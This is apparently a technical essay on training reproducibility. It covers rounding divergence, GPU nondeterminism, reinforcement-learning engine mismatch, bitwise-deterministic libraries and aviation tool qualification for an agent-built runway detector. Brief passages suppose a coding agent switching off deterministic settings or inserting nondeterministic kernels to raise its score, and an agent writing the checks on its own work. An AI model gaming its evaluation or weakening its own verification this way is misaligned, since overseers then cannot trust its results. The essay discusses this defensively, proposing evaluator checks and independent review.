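A difference in the tenth decimal place would hardly matter if it stayed there. To see why it can grow, suppose two runs are identical until step t, when their weights differ by a small amount δₜ. Both then take the step wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ. Their gradients also differ slightly, because each run computes its gradient at its own weights. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, the difference after the step is approximately

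δₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ηλ) δₜ + rₜ

where rₜ is any new rounding difference from that step. If ηλ is between 0 and 2, the old difference shrinks. If the loss curves downwards, λ is negative and the difference grows. It also grows if the curvature is so strong that ηλ exceeds 2, because both runs overshoot the minimum.

Suppose ηλ is −0.01 in some direction. The difference then grows by 1% per step, or about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. If the curvature stayed the same, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ would reach about 2 × 10⁻⁶ after 1,000 steps and 0.04 after 2,000. In a real network the curvature keeps changing, so this example only illustrates the mechanism.

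Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier deterministically, then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that the 32-bit format allows. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the gap had closed to about 0.1 points, with both models near 90%, but their weights were different. The same test on linear models, which have no hidden layers, showed almost no effect, but adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

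*A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) provides good evidence that rounding alone can make two runs diverge. It describes two checks for other sources of randomness. In the first, two trials with all seeds fixed and no added rounding error had the same accuracy at every recorded point, ending at 93.47%. In the second, the researchers varied the rounding by scaling with different integers. Scaling by a further power of two should make no difference, because it changes only the exponent of a binary number and so causes no rounding, and the trajectories did stay the same.

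To study the effect of ordinary GPU nondeterminism alone, Shanmugavelu and colleagues at Oak Ridge trained 1,000 copies of a small network that sorts scientific papers into seven subjects using the citations between them. Only one operation, which uses atomic additions, could vary between runs. After ten passes through the data, all 1,000 models had different weights, although their losses were similar. The experiment gives little evidence about whether the differences grow during training. The average relative difference, in the researchers' units, rose only from 1.414 after the first pass to 1.418 after the tenth, a tiny change compared with the spread between runs. Ten passes on a small network may be too few to show growth.

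Later work suggests that the timing of a difference matters a great deal. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an image classifier with identical noise and perturbed one of them at a chosen moment. To check whether the final models lay in the same low region of the loss, they measured how far the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of weights. Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to send the copies to different regions. The same perturbations had a much smaller effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large perturbations had any effect on this measure. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar transition from a chaotic early phase to a more stable one.

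This appears to conflict with the findings of Summers and Dinneen, who kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, let them vary afterwards, and found nearly as much spread in the final accuracy. However, Kwok and colleagues perturbed a run only once, while Summers and Dinneen let it vary at every later step. Two models can also lie in the same region of the loss and still disagree on some test images. Rounding differences may therefore still affect a run after its early phase.

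Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between two runs does not grow exponentially throughout training, as it would if the curvature were constant. The simple formula is therefore unsuitable for predicting how far apart two reruns will end up. Starting from pretrained weights usually makes training more stable, which should help a runway detector built on a downloaded network. For some language models, however, longer pretraining made later training less stable.

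### When the model generates its own training data

The runway detector learns from a fixed set of images, but in reinforcement learning, a language model generates much of its training data during the run. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The data D in w = T(D, C, h, s, E) then depend on the weights at each step, so a rounding difference can change what the model trains on next.

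An inference engine, software designed to generate text quickly, usually writes the answers, and a separate training engine computes the gradients. The inference engine processes many requests together, and the number varies with the load, so its kernels may add numbers in a different order from one moment to the next. Thinking Machines asked a large language model for 1,000 answers to the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. They set the model to always choose the most probable token, which in principle removes randomness, but still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests are processed together, all 1,000 answers were the same.

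Reinforcement learning normally samples tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same tokens, because rounding can change their probabilities. Suppose the engine chooses token A if a random number between 0 and 1 is below A's probability, and the seed fixes that number at 0.4991. If rounding changes A's probability from 0.4990 to 0.4992, the engine chooses A instead of another token, and everything after it may change.

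Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much hardware and batch size affect generated answers. They tested four language models on five mathematics and programming benchmarks in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The models always chose the most probable token. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

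| Model | bfloat16 | 16-bit (FP16) | 32-bit (FP32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and so have more chances to diverge. In bfloat16, the length of their answers also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. On 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

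The 9-point spread comes from a benchmark of only 30 problems, where each answer is worth 3.3 points, so it corresponds to fewer than three answers. The spread was far smaller on the larger benchmarks. It is also a difference between configurations, not between reruns of one configuration. Yuan and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the scheduling of parallel threads, and Thinking Machines quotes their explanation as an example of the common view that it corrects. The measurements fit the correction well, since GPU type, GPU count and batch size can all change the order of addition without any race between threads. Yuan and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, so their study shows how generated data can vary but not how much the trained weights would.

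Reinforcement learning has a further problem, because the two engines may disagree about the same model. Let μ be the probabilities that the inference engine assigns to answers and π those of the training engine. The training is meant to follow the gradient

E over y ~ π of [ R(y) ∇ log π(y) ]

where R(y) is the score of answer y. In practice, the answers come from μ. As *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) explains, the gradient is then biased unless the developer corrects for the difference. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the mismatch into a numerical part, which stayed roughly constant in their experiments, and a part that comes from sampling with outdated weights, which grows as the trainer moves on.

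Small numerical differences between the inference engine and the training engine can ruin a reinforcement learning run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports training a 30-billion-parameter model with an ordinary inference engine and with one that matched the training engine bit for bit. With the ordinary engine, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching engine, it continued to rise, reaching 0.753. Thinking Machines likewise saw the reward collapse in an uncorrected run, but found that a standard correction for the mismatch also kept training stable.

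A run can be reproducible despite a mismatch between the engines. If each engine always gives the same output for the same input, a rerun will produce the same biased gradients and, if the first run collapsed, the same collapse. The rerun will differ if the inference engine's results depend on its load, or if the system updates the engine's weights whenever the trainer is ready. With such updates, the weights that produce an answer depend on when it is generated. To repeat such a run, a team has to control the timing of the updates as well as the arithmetic, or save the generated answers and train on those.

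## Bitwise reproducibility: how identical reruns are obtained and what they cost

The runway team can check a rerun for bitwise reproducibility by hashing both sets of weights and comparing the hashes, with no tolerance to choose. But a claim of bitwise reproducibility means little until the team states where the rerun may take place. In the notation of w = T(D, C, h, s, E), a run is bitwise reproducible over a set of environments 𝓔 if every execution, in any environment E in 𝓔, gives

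T(D, C, h, s, E) = w

for one and the same w. The set might contain a single machine. It might contain every machine of one type, with the same GPU model, number of GPUs and software versions. At its widest, it contains any machine that can run the code.

Papers differ in how they use the terms "determinism" and "reproducibility". *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses "determinism" for agreement on one machine and "reproducibility" for agreement across different hardware. A run described as deterministic may therefore not repeat on an assessor's own computer.

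### Settings in the training framework

PyTorch has settings for repeating a run on one platform, device and release. Its *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU with the same seed.

A developer first seeds every random number generator, including those in the processes that load data, and turns off cuDNN's automatic kernel selection. The chosen kernel may still use atomic additions, so the developer also calls `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. PyTorch uses a deterministic version of each affected operation, or stops with an error if none is available.

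PyTorch's `warn_only=True` option replaces the error for nondeterministic operations with a warning. With it set, the fast attention kernels print one warning and still run nondeterministically, so a team that never reads the log could easily believe that its run is repeatable.

TAO, NVIDIA's toolkit for training vision networks, would suit the runway detector. According to NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, TAO has used deterministic settings by default since version 7.0.1, with a seed of 1234. It uses the warning option so that existing training jobs keep working, and replaces the fast attention kernels with a slower deterministic one that needs more memory. Some detectors also use deformable attention, which samples the image at learned positions. Its gradients stay nondeterministic unless the user sets a separate flag, `precise_msda`. For the gradient of bilinear interpolation,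 which several networks use for resizing, TAO only prints a warning. NVIDIA expects identical results only with the same GPU architecture, library versions and number of GPUs. Finding `deterministic: true` in a configuration file is therefore weak evidence that a rerun will be identical, and the team still has to run the training twice and compare the results.

The documentation is not fully reliable either. PyTorch's page gives `index_add_` as its example of an operation that stops with an error because it has no deterministic version, but NVIDIA uses a deterministic version of it in its deformable attention. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of memory caches in language models, reports that a repeat of the same computation matched at only 30% of text positions, and that PyTorch's deterministic mode did not fix the mismatch. The cause was cuDNN's attention kernel, whose forward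 pass PyTorch's page lists as deterministic. With that kernel disabled, every position matched, even on other machines of the same kind, and the model generated text no more slowly.

### Kernels that add in a fixed order

The settings can select a deterministic kernel only if someone has written one. For a sum, such a kernel is fairly simple. In NVIDIA's CCCL library, each thread adds its own numbers, groups of threads combine their results in a fixed tree, and a second kernel adds the group totals. Reruns on the same GPU model give exactly the same sum. A stricter mode gives the same sum on different NVIDIA GPUs by sorting the numbers into three ranges of magnitude and accumulating them in a fixed structure. So far, NVIDIA offers this choice of modes only for sums and similar reductions.

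Attention gradients are harder to reproduce exactly because many cores contribute to the same number. One solution is to make the cores add their contributions in a fixed order, but this leaves some of them idle. Suppose four cores must each add to the same four blocks of a gradient. If they all start with block 1, three have to wait. Qiang and colleagues reduce the waiting by starting core 1 on block 1, core 2 on block 2 and so on. Each core then moves to the next block, returning to block 1 after block 4. No two cores need the same block at once, and each block still receives its contributions in the same order on every run.

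The other solution is to give each core its own buffer and add the buffers in a fixed order afterwards. This uses more memory. If 100 cores each kept a full copy of a 10-megabyte gradient, they would need a gigabyte in total. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this method for the gradients of its attention layers, along with batch-invariant kernels for text generation. The developers wanted bitwise identical results across pretraining, later training and use, partly so that they could replay a sudden jump in the loss and find its cause. They report "minimal performance overhead" but give no overall figure.

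According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of the inference engine SGLang adopted batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines and, with another project, extended them to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

### The same bits on a CPU and a GPU

Fixing the order of addition does not guarantee the same bits on every machine, because the basic operations can also differ. For example, GNU's and Intel's mathematics libraries compute logarithms to different precision. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) presents an open-source library from Microsoft Research that combines two rules to remove both kinds of difference.

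The first rule is correct rounding. For each basic operation, such as division, square root or logarithm, RepDL returns the exact mathematical result rounded to the nearest number the format can represent. Only one number satisfies this rule, so every processor must return the same result.

The second rule, order invariance, means that RepDL always combines the basic operations in the same sequence. By default, it adds the terms of a sum one after another. It also fixes how it evaluates a formula. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values, has several algebraically equal forms:

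((x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)) · w + b

(w / √(σ² + ε)) · (x − μ) + b

On a computer these can round differently, so RepDL gives each form its own function name. It also disables compiler optimisations that would rearrange the arithmetic.

A parallel processor can add the terms of each sum one by one and still keep all its cores busy, because a network has many separate sums to compute. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, some layers compute 256 × 56 × 56 = 802,816 independent sums for each image, far more than the 6,912 cores of an Nvidia A100 GPU. Xie and colleagues describe the slowdown from adding in order as mild, though they publish no measurements. RepDL supports only 32-bit numbers, because the units that GPUs use for fast low-precision multiplication do not follow a common standard.

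Gensyn, the company behind Open-1B, has a similar library called RepOps. *Verde* (2025) describes an early version that worked on one GPU at a time. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues extended it to a cluster and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 48 GPUs. They report that anyone can repeat any training step bit for bit on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU.

To produce identical results on different processors, RepOps has to remove differences in how they handle numbers. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw different random numbers from the same seed, so RepOps calculates the i-th number directly from the seed and i. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other processors do the same. It also rounds a × b before adding c, whereas RepDL does both in one instruction and rounds once. Either convention is reproducible, but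 the same network trained with the two libraries could end up with different weights, so the library is itself a configuration item.

### Measured costs

The published slowdowns vary widely, partly because some describe a single operation and others a whole training run.

| Method | Measurement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-order attention gradients (Qiang and colleagues) | Throughput of that operation | Up to 37.9% lower |
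| Identical sums on different GPUs (NVIDIA) | Time for large sums | 20–30% longer |
| Batch-invariant text generation (*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*) | Throughput | 61.5% lower at first, about 34% after optimisation |
| RepOps on one GPU (*Verde*) | Training a small language model | Up to 300% overhead |
| RepOps on 48 GPUs (Donaghy and colleagues) | Training throughput compared with optimised PyTorch | 5.2 times lower |

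For reruns on the same type of machine, the performance loss across the whole run is probably well below 37.9%. Attention gradients are only part of the computation, and Qiang and colleagues find that a fixed order slows most other operations only slightly when batches are large. Their improved schedules made computing attention gradients up to 1.28 times faster, but sped up a whole layer of the network by only about 5% on average.

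Producing identical bits on any machine slows training much more. The 5.2-fold slowdown for Open-1B excludes the hash that Gensyn computed at every step. With hashing, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for optimised PyTorch, so the actual run was about 6.7 times slower. Gensyn also trained with 8-bit integers because its reproducible 16-bit kernels were slower still. After 400 billion tokens, the model's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit comparison run.

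The runway team can avoid slowing down all 100 runs by letting the agent search at full speed and then training the winning script once more in deterministic mode. Even if that final run took 6.7 times as long, it would add less than 7% to the total training time of the 100 runs. The team would have to deliver the weights from the deterministic run and test them separately, because they would differ from the weights the agent scored.

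### Finding bugs by comparing bits

ByteDance uses identical reruns to debug the training of its language models. In one run on about a thousand GPUs, an alert flagged abnormal gradients after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days repeating the run and swapping components without finding the cause. It turned out to be a race between threads in one kernel, which corrupted a few rows of a gradient when certain rare patterns of tokens appeared. When the faulty run first departed from a correct one, the loss differed by only 0.00001.

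Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, describe the tool that ByteDance now uses for such cases. It compares two runs that should compute the same model, and records the arrays of numbers that enter and leave each major operation, such as an attention layer. If a₁, a₂, … are the arrays from one run and b₁, b₂, … the corresponding arrays from the other, OpGuard finds the largest k for which

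aᵢ = bᵢ, bit for bit, for all i ≤ k

The fault then usually lies in operation k + 1 or just before it. Zhou and colleagues considered allowing a tolerance, but a difference of 10⁻⁴ can be harmless in one layer and a serious bug in another.

For this to work, OpGuard first has to remove harmless variation by fixing the seeds, the order of the data, the choice of library kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their gradients. It deliberately does not control custom kernels, because ByteDance treats it as a bug if such a kernel gives different bits when its timing changes. When the researchers removed these controls and allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ instead, OpGuard pinpointed only 10 of 20 faults.

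Saving every array in full would make training about 3,000 times slower. OpGuard instead reduces each array to a 32-bit fingerprint by combining its bits with exclusive-or. Training then takes 1.25 to 1.45 times as long in the usual mode, and up to 1.95 times as long if the tool checks every operation.

By the time of publication, engineers had used OpGuard on 20 production failures, five of which are in the table. The times with OpGuard are the engineers' own estimates.

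| Fault | Manual diagnosis | With OpGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Race between threads in a gradient kernel | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Deterministic setting left off | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| GPUs combining gradients in a different order | 3 days | 10 minutes |
| Hardware fault that flipped one bit | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| Optimiser state lost when resuming a run | 3 days | 5 minutes |

### Resuming on a different number of GPUs

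Long training runs often stop and resume from a checkpoint. For a resumed run to match an uninterrupted one bit for bit on the same number of GPUs, the checkpoint must contain the weights, the state of the optimiser and random generators, the position in the data, and any counters that control the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues cite Google's PaLM as a model whose developers achieved this from any checkpoint.

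If a GPU fails and the team resumes training with fewer GPUs, the data order may change too. Gensyn avoids this by numbering the pieces of training text in one fixed sequence. With R GPUs, GPU r takes the pieces whose number leaves remainder r when divided by R, so each step uses the same text regardless of the number of GPUs.

The rounding can still change with the number of GPUs. Gensyn's replay tool avoids this by simulating the original GPUs one after another on a single machine. A run that moved from 48 GPUs to 32 at step 10,000 could therefore be bitwise reproducible if the change is recorded and the rerun simulates both layouts.

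### A silent hardware fault

A faulty chip can occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error. OpGuard found 21 machines at ByteDance that did this, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks.

If such a fault occurs once while the runway detector is training, a rerun on a healthy machine gives different weights, even though the team recorded everything correctly. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that a record is missing or false. A third run on another machine would usually show which of the first two was wrong.

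A chip that makes the same error every time is harder to detect, because two runs on that machine will produce the same wrong result. An assessor should therefore prefer a rerun on a different machine of the same type. A rerun on fewer machines may also miss the fault. When ByteDance repeated a failed 1,024-machine run on 512 machines, the failure did not recur because the faulty machine was not among them.

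### A GPU that is no longer sold

An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, but GPU models go out of production within a few years. A container image preserves the libraries but not the chip, so if the runway detector can be reproduced on only one type of machine, it can no longer be reproduced once the last of those machines breaks.

The company could store spare machines or train with a library such as RepDL. RepDL defines its results by the arithmetic standard and its own source code, so a future processor that follows the standard should give the same bits. A small detector might be retrainable on ordinary CPUs, given enough time. But the team has to choose RepDL before training, because it can't recreate weights that came from ordinary GPU kernels. With RepOps, the company would also need lasting access to the software, which Gensyn describes as proprietary. If the old hardware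 is gone and the original model wasn't trained with such a library, the team can only show that a new model behaves like the old one.

### An agent that installs a faster kernel

In the *autoresearch* loop, the deterministic settings could be in the script that the agent edits. Faster kernels fit more steps into the five-minute limit, so an agent told only to improve the score might switch the settings off or write a faster kernel that uses atomic additions. Because each run ends at a time limit, the team also has to log the number of steps and stop the rerun after the same number.

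Some agent-written kernels produce results that depend on how the work is grouped. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published agent-written kernels that process batches and found 19 in which the result for one input could change with the rest of the batch. One attention kernel used the batch size to decide how many parts to split a sum into. Ordinary tests miss this dependence because they accept any result within a tolerance of the correct one.

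Bao and colleagues then added two checks to the agents' loop. One searches the code for places where the batch size affects how a sum is split. The other runs the same input in different batches and compares the outputs bit by bit. A kernel that fails goes back to the agent with an explanation, and only kernels that pass get a speed score. The share of kernels with batch-independent results rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of the original speedup. These kernels were for running language models, so the failure rate may differ for training. A training run with a fixed batch size could also repeat exactly even with a kernel whose results depend on batch size, until someone changes the number of GPUs.

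The runway team could add a similar check to its evaluator by running the first 50 steps of each edited script twice and rejecting the edit if the weights differ. This would catch most atomic additions with little extra compute, but not a rare race like the one at ByteDance. For edits that should change nothing, it would also be useful to compare the final weights with those from the previous script. If the agent tidies the data-loading code and the weights are still identical after a full run, the edit had no effect on the model.

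### What an identical rerun proves

If an assessor runs the training from the runway team's archive on a clean machine of the declared type and gets exactly the delivered weights, the archive contains everything needed to produce them. The match also shows that the declared pipeline produces the delivered weights, and that nobody secretly added images that affected the result or adjusted the weights afterwards. An accidental match is unlikely enough to ignore.

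The conclusion depends on how the assessor does the rerun. On the team's own computer, the script might read an undeclared file that is still on the disk, and the weights would match even though the archive is incomplete. The hash also has to be cryptographic. OpGuard's fingerprint is good enough for finding bugs, but it stays the same if someone swaps two rows of weights.

A matching rerun doesn't show whether the declared data are good or the model is accurate. A detector that misses half of all runways can still be reproducible, and if the declared images include poisoned ones, the rerun will reproduce the hidden behaviour they cause. Donaghy and colleagues note that a reproducible model can also be biased, although an auditor can at least inspect all the data behind it.

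An identical rerun also doesn't show that the pipeline is sound, because it repeats most mistakes in the code. In 11 of the 20 failures at ByteDance, the engineers found the fault by comparing the run with a different configuration, an earlier version or another framework. One of these faults was a missing step in the code that recomputes intermediate results to save memory, and rerunning the same code would have repeated the error. If the runway team had accidentally put test images into the training set, every rerun would return the same inflated accuracy.

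## Rerunning the training and repeating the agent's search

An assessor can rerun the runway detector's training without the agent that wrote the script. The agent made its hundred edits the night before, leaving one script, one data set and one seed. Piga and Forgione therefore locate the main reproducibility problem in the automated process that selected the model rather than in the model itself.

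The notation from earlier makes the separation exact. At turn k the agent A reads the log Lₖ₋₁ and writes a script

τₖ = A(Lₖ₋₁, uₖ)

where uₖ stands for everything else that affects its output, such as the random choice of words and the rounding on the GPUs that run the language model. If τ* is the winning script, which contains both the code C and the hyperparameters h, the delivered weights are

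w = T(D, τ*, s, E)

The second formula contains neither A nor u, so a person who happened to write the same script would get the same weights. For the same reason, a successful rerun doesn't show how likely the agent was to arrive at τ*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes this gap in ordinary software development, where the tests pass and the reviewer sees a compact change, but the record may not show whether another run of the agent would give the same result.

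In Piga and Forgione's search for a drone model, the agent tried 31 candidates, including the starting network, and eight of them improved on the best score so far. Their public repository contains the winner and its training procedure, so a reader can train it without repeating the other 30. This takes three training runs, because the final model averages the predictions of three trained networks.

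### How much repeated searches differ

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured both kinds of repetition on the same task. An agent had up to 40 experiments per search to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program used XGBoost, a library that combines many small decision trees. The researchers paired three harnesses (the software that controls what a language model sees and which tools it can use) with two language models, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same prompt, data and compute budget. They scored the results on a million flights that no agent had seen, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

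The starting program scored 0.7148. Searches that followed the data rules averaged between 0.736 and 0.746, depending on the pairing. All of them beat the starting program, the weakest by only 0.0007. The typical standard deviation between searches of one pairing was 0.0107. When the researchers retrained delivered programs without the agent, the scores they checked were within about 0.0002 of the originals. The spread between searches was roughly fifty times larger than the change from retraining. The ratio would be smaller for a neural network such as the runway detector, because decision trees' scores vary little between training runs.

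Some of that variation was specific to the year of the data. The agents had tuned their programs on 2006 flights. On 2007 flights, the programs kept only a third of their gain, and the spread between searches halved.

Two searches can also reach similar scores by different means. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents published scientific models to improve, with eight GPUs and twelve hours for each search. On six of their 20 benchmarks, they ran the same agent, Claude Opus 4.6, four times. The table gives each search's improvement over the published model.

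| Benchmark | Task | Improvement in four searches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Classifying short-lived astronomical events | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 |
| DART-Eval | Predicting chromatin activity from DNA | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 |
| TIDMAD | Removing noise from dark-matter signals | 7.4, 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 |
| CheMixHub | Predicting properties of chemical mixtures | 11.9, 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 |
| Mars-Bench | Finding terrain types and cones on Mars | 46.4, 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 |
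| PFDelta | Calculating power flow in electricity grids | 64.4, 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 |

Gains from routine engineering recurred in every search. On Mars-Bench, most of the improvement came from a stronger backbone, the general-purpose part of an image network, and the agent found one in all four searches. On PFDelta, the larger gains came from a less obvious change, adding the benchmark's score to the training loss. That score measures how far a model's predictions violate the balance of power in the grid. The agent made this change in only two of the four searches, and the other two achieved about half the gain.

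Limited evidence, from one benchmark and four searches, suggests that insights recur less often than engineering gains. This is still a reason for the runway team to keep every script, because a second search would probably find a better learning-rate schedule but might not find an unusual loss function again.

### Why temperature zero does not make an agent repeatable

A language model chooses each token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so an agent might seem certain to repeat itself.

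Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' results vary between repeated attempts at software repair. They combined three language models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and had each combination attempt the same 500 programming problems ten times. This produced 60,000 trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's text and the output of its tools. Within each combination, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the worst and best repeats. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread, and for one model and harness it raised the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

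Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the point at which two attempts diverged. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. After diverging, the attempts could still end very differently. In one case, two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, and then one continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. In the first attempt, the model looked in a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

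Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the differences at temperature 0 to the inference engine and the agent's environment. Rounding in the engine can be enough to change the output, as in Thinking Machines' test with the prompt about Feynman. The agents Bjarnason and colleagues studied did short repair tasks. An agent that trains models all night has many more opportunities to diverge, and the training scores it reads also vary from run to run.

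### What a pinned open-weight agent would restore

A company that rents its language model may be unable to repeat a search even approximately, because the supplier can withdraw the model or, less noticeably, change it without saying so. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every harness and the name of every model, but the hosting services chose which build to run under each name, and the researchers had no record of which ones they used. They point out that the build, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

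Their figures show how hard such a change would be to detect from results alone. A larger model from the same family as one of theirs scored 0.0091 AUC higher on average. Suppose a service quietly replaced the larger model with the smaller one. The researchers estimate the number of searches needed on each side of a comparison as

n ≈ 16σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between searches and Δ the difference to detect. With σ = 0.0104 and Δ = 0.0091, a team would need about 21 searches from before the change and 21 from after it. With one search from each, the smaller model would come out ahead 28% of the time.

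An open-weight model avoids this problem because the company can download the weights, hash them and archive them with the harness and the instructions. Years later, it could run a new search with the same agent. The new search would probably still produce a different script, but it would be a fresh sample from the same process.

Piga and Forgione expect that also fixing the model's settings and seeds would make the search itself reproducible, but the results at temperature 0 suggest that this is not enough with ordinary software. Two of the three models in that experiment ran on vLLM, a widely used inference engine, on machines the researchers controlled, and their attempts still diverged. The team would also need batch-invariant kernels, so that the same context always gives the same probabilities, and deterministic training limited by steps instead of minutes. It would have to remove changing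 text, such as timestamps and live web pages, from whatever the agent reads.

The team could keep the temperature above 0, because a seeded random choice repeats if the probabilities repeat exactly. Setting the temperature to 0 can make an agent worse. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% at temperature 0.

An identical repeat of the search would show that the declared agent, starting from the declared instructions, produces the logged edits without unrecorded help from a person. It would also repeat every poor decision the agent made. A pinned agent is probably more useful for experiments than for identical repeats. For example, an investigator could restore the context before edit 37, let the agent continue 50 times, and count how often it makes the same edit. This experiment requires the archived weights but not bitwise reproducibility.

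### The argument from the human developer

Many engineers will doubt that any of this is necessary, since nobody ever asked a human developer to have the same idea twice. Their argument has three premises:

1. Assurance has never required a human developer's thinking to be repeatable.
2. A development agent stands where the developer stood.
3. For the human developer, it was enough to control the outputs: the code, the data and the trained model.

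It follows that a company can control the agent's outputs in the same way and need not be able to repeat the search.

The claim about human thinking is correct for aviation. None of EASA's learning-assurance objectives requires two engineers to design the same network independently. The closest is the stability analysis under LM-11, where the applicant varies the design choices but does not repeat the reasoning behind them.

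Controlling outputs was enough because somebody other than the developer examined them, so the developer could reach a design by any route. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls for more independent verification as the consequences of a failure become more serious. If an agent writes the training script, the evaluator and the tests, the checks are no longer independent, even if the company archives every file.

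Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, measured the benefit of independent checking by placing 46 deliberate faults in three small software services and comparing two sets of tests. The agent that built the service wrote one set, and a second agent, which had not seen the builder's conversation, wrote the other. The second agent's tests detected more of the faults. The builders' original programs were correct, but their tests covered only some of the required behaviour. Using a model from a different supplier for the second agent did not increase detection, and that model sometimes wrote a test that expected the wrong answer. Three small services are limited evidence, but the runway team could reasonably conclude that its development agent should not write the checks on its own work, and that a separate agent with a fresh context is better than none.

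### Whether the agent counts as a tool

An assessor could reject the comparison with a human developer and treat the agent as a tool. In aviation, a tool may need to be qualified under DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe). EASA recognises this standard in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper by users of these standards, says, much as EASA does for AI-based tools, that a company has to qualify a tool only if it relies on output that nobody verifies independently. Companies usually don't qualify compilers, because testing the finished software also tests the compiler's output.

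The required effort varies widely. A program that generates unreviewed source code for the most critical software has to meet all 76 objectives at the strictest level, TQL-1. Most tools fall under TQL-5, which has 14 objectives and covers tools that can miss an error but cannot put one into the product. A development agent can put an error into a training script. If it also searches the images for wrong labels and nobody repeats that check, it can miss errors too.

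Qualifying a language model to a strict level looks impractical. DO-330 is meant to ensure that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*). From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's requirements have to describe all of its functions, and somebody has to verify the tool against them. Nobody has such a description for a general-purpose language model. The company also has to analyse which checks to repeat whenever a qualified tool changes, and it can't do that if the supplier changes a hosted model without notice.

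Under DO-178B, the US guidance that preceded DO-178C, a company could qualify only deterministic tools, meaning tools that produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. According to a research report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the agency later relaxed this definition to include tools whose output varied, if the company showed that every possible variation was correct. The relaxed definition did not cover tools that affect the final executable image, the file that goes onto the aircraft. The same input still had to produce exactly the same file.

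For the runway detector, the relaxed definition might cover an agent that writes a different script each night, if the team could show that every script the agent might write would be correct. The team almost certainly could not show this in advance, though it can check the one script it intends to use. The training run produces the weights file, which is the closest equivalent of the executable image, so by analogy the strict definition would require bitwise reproducible training. EASA's learning-assurance objectives do not include that requirement.

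The simplest approach is to verify the winning script as if an unknown contractor had delivered it, without relying on the agent as evidence that the script is correct. This follows long-standing practice. The FAA report found only a handful of qualified development tools, and some companies had given up on qualifying a tool after estimating the cost.

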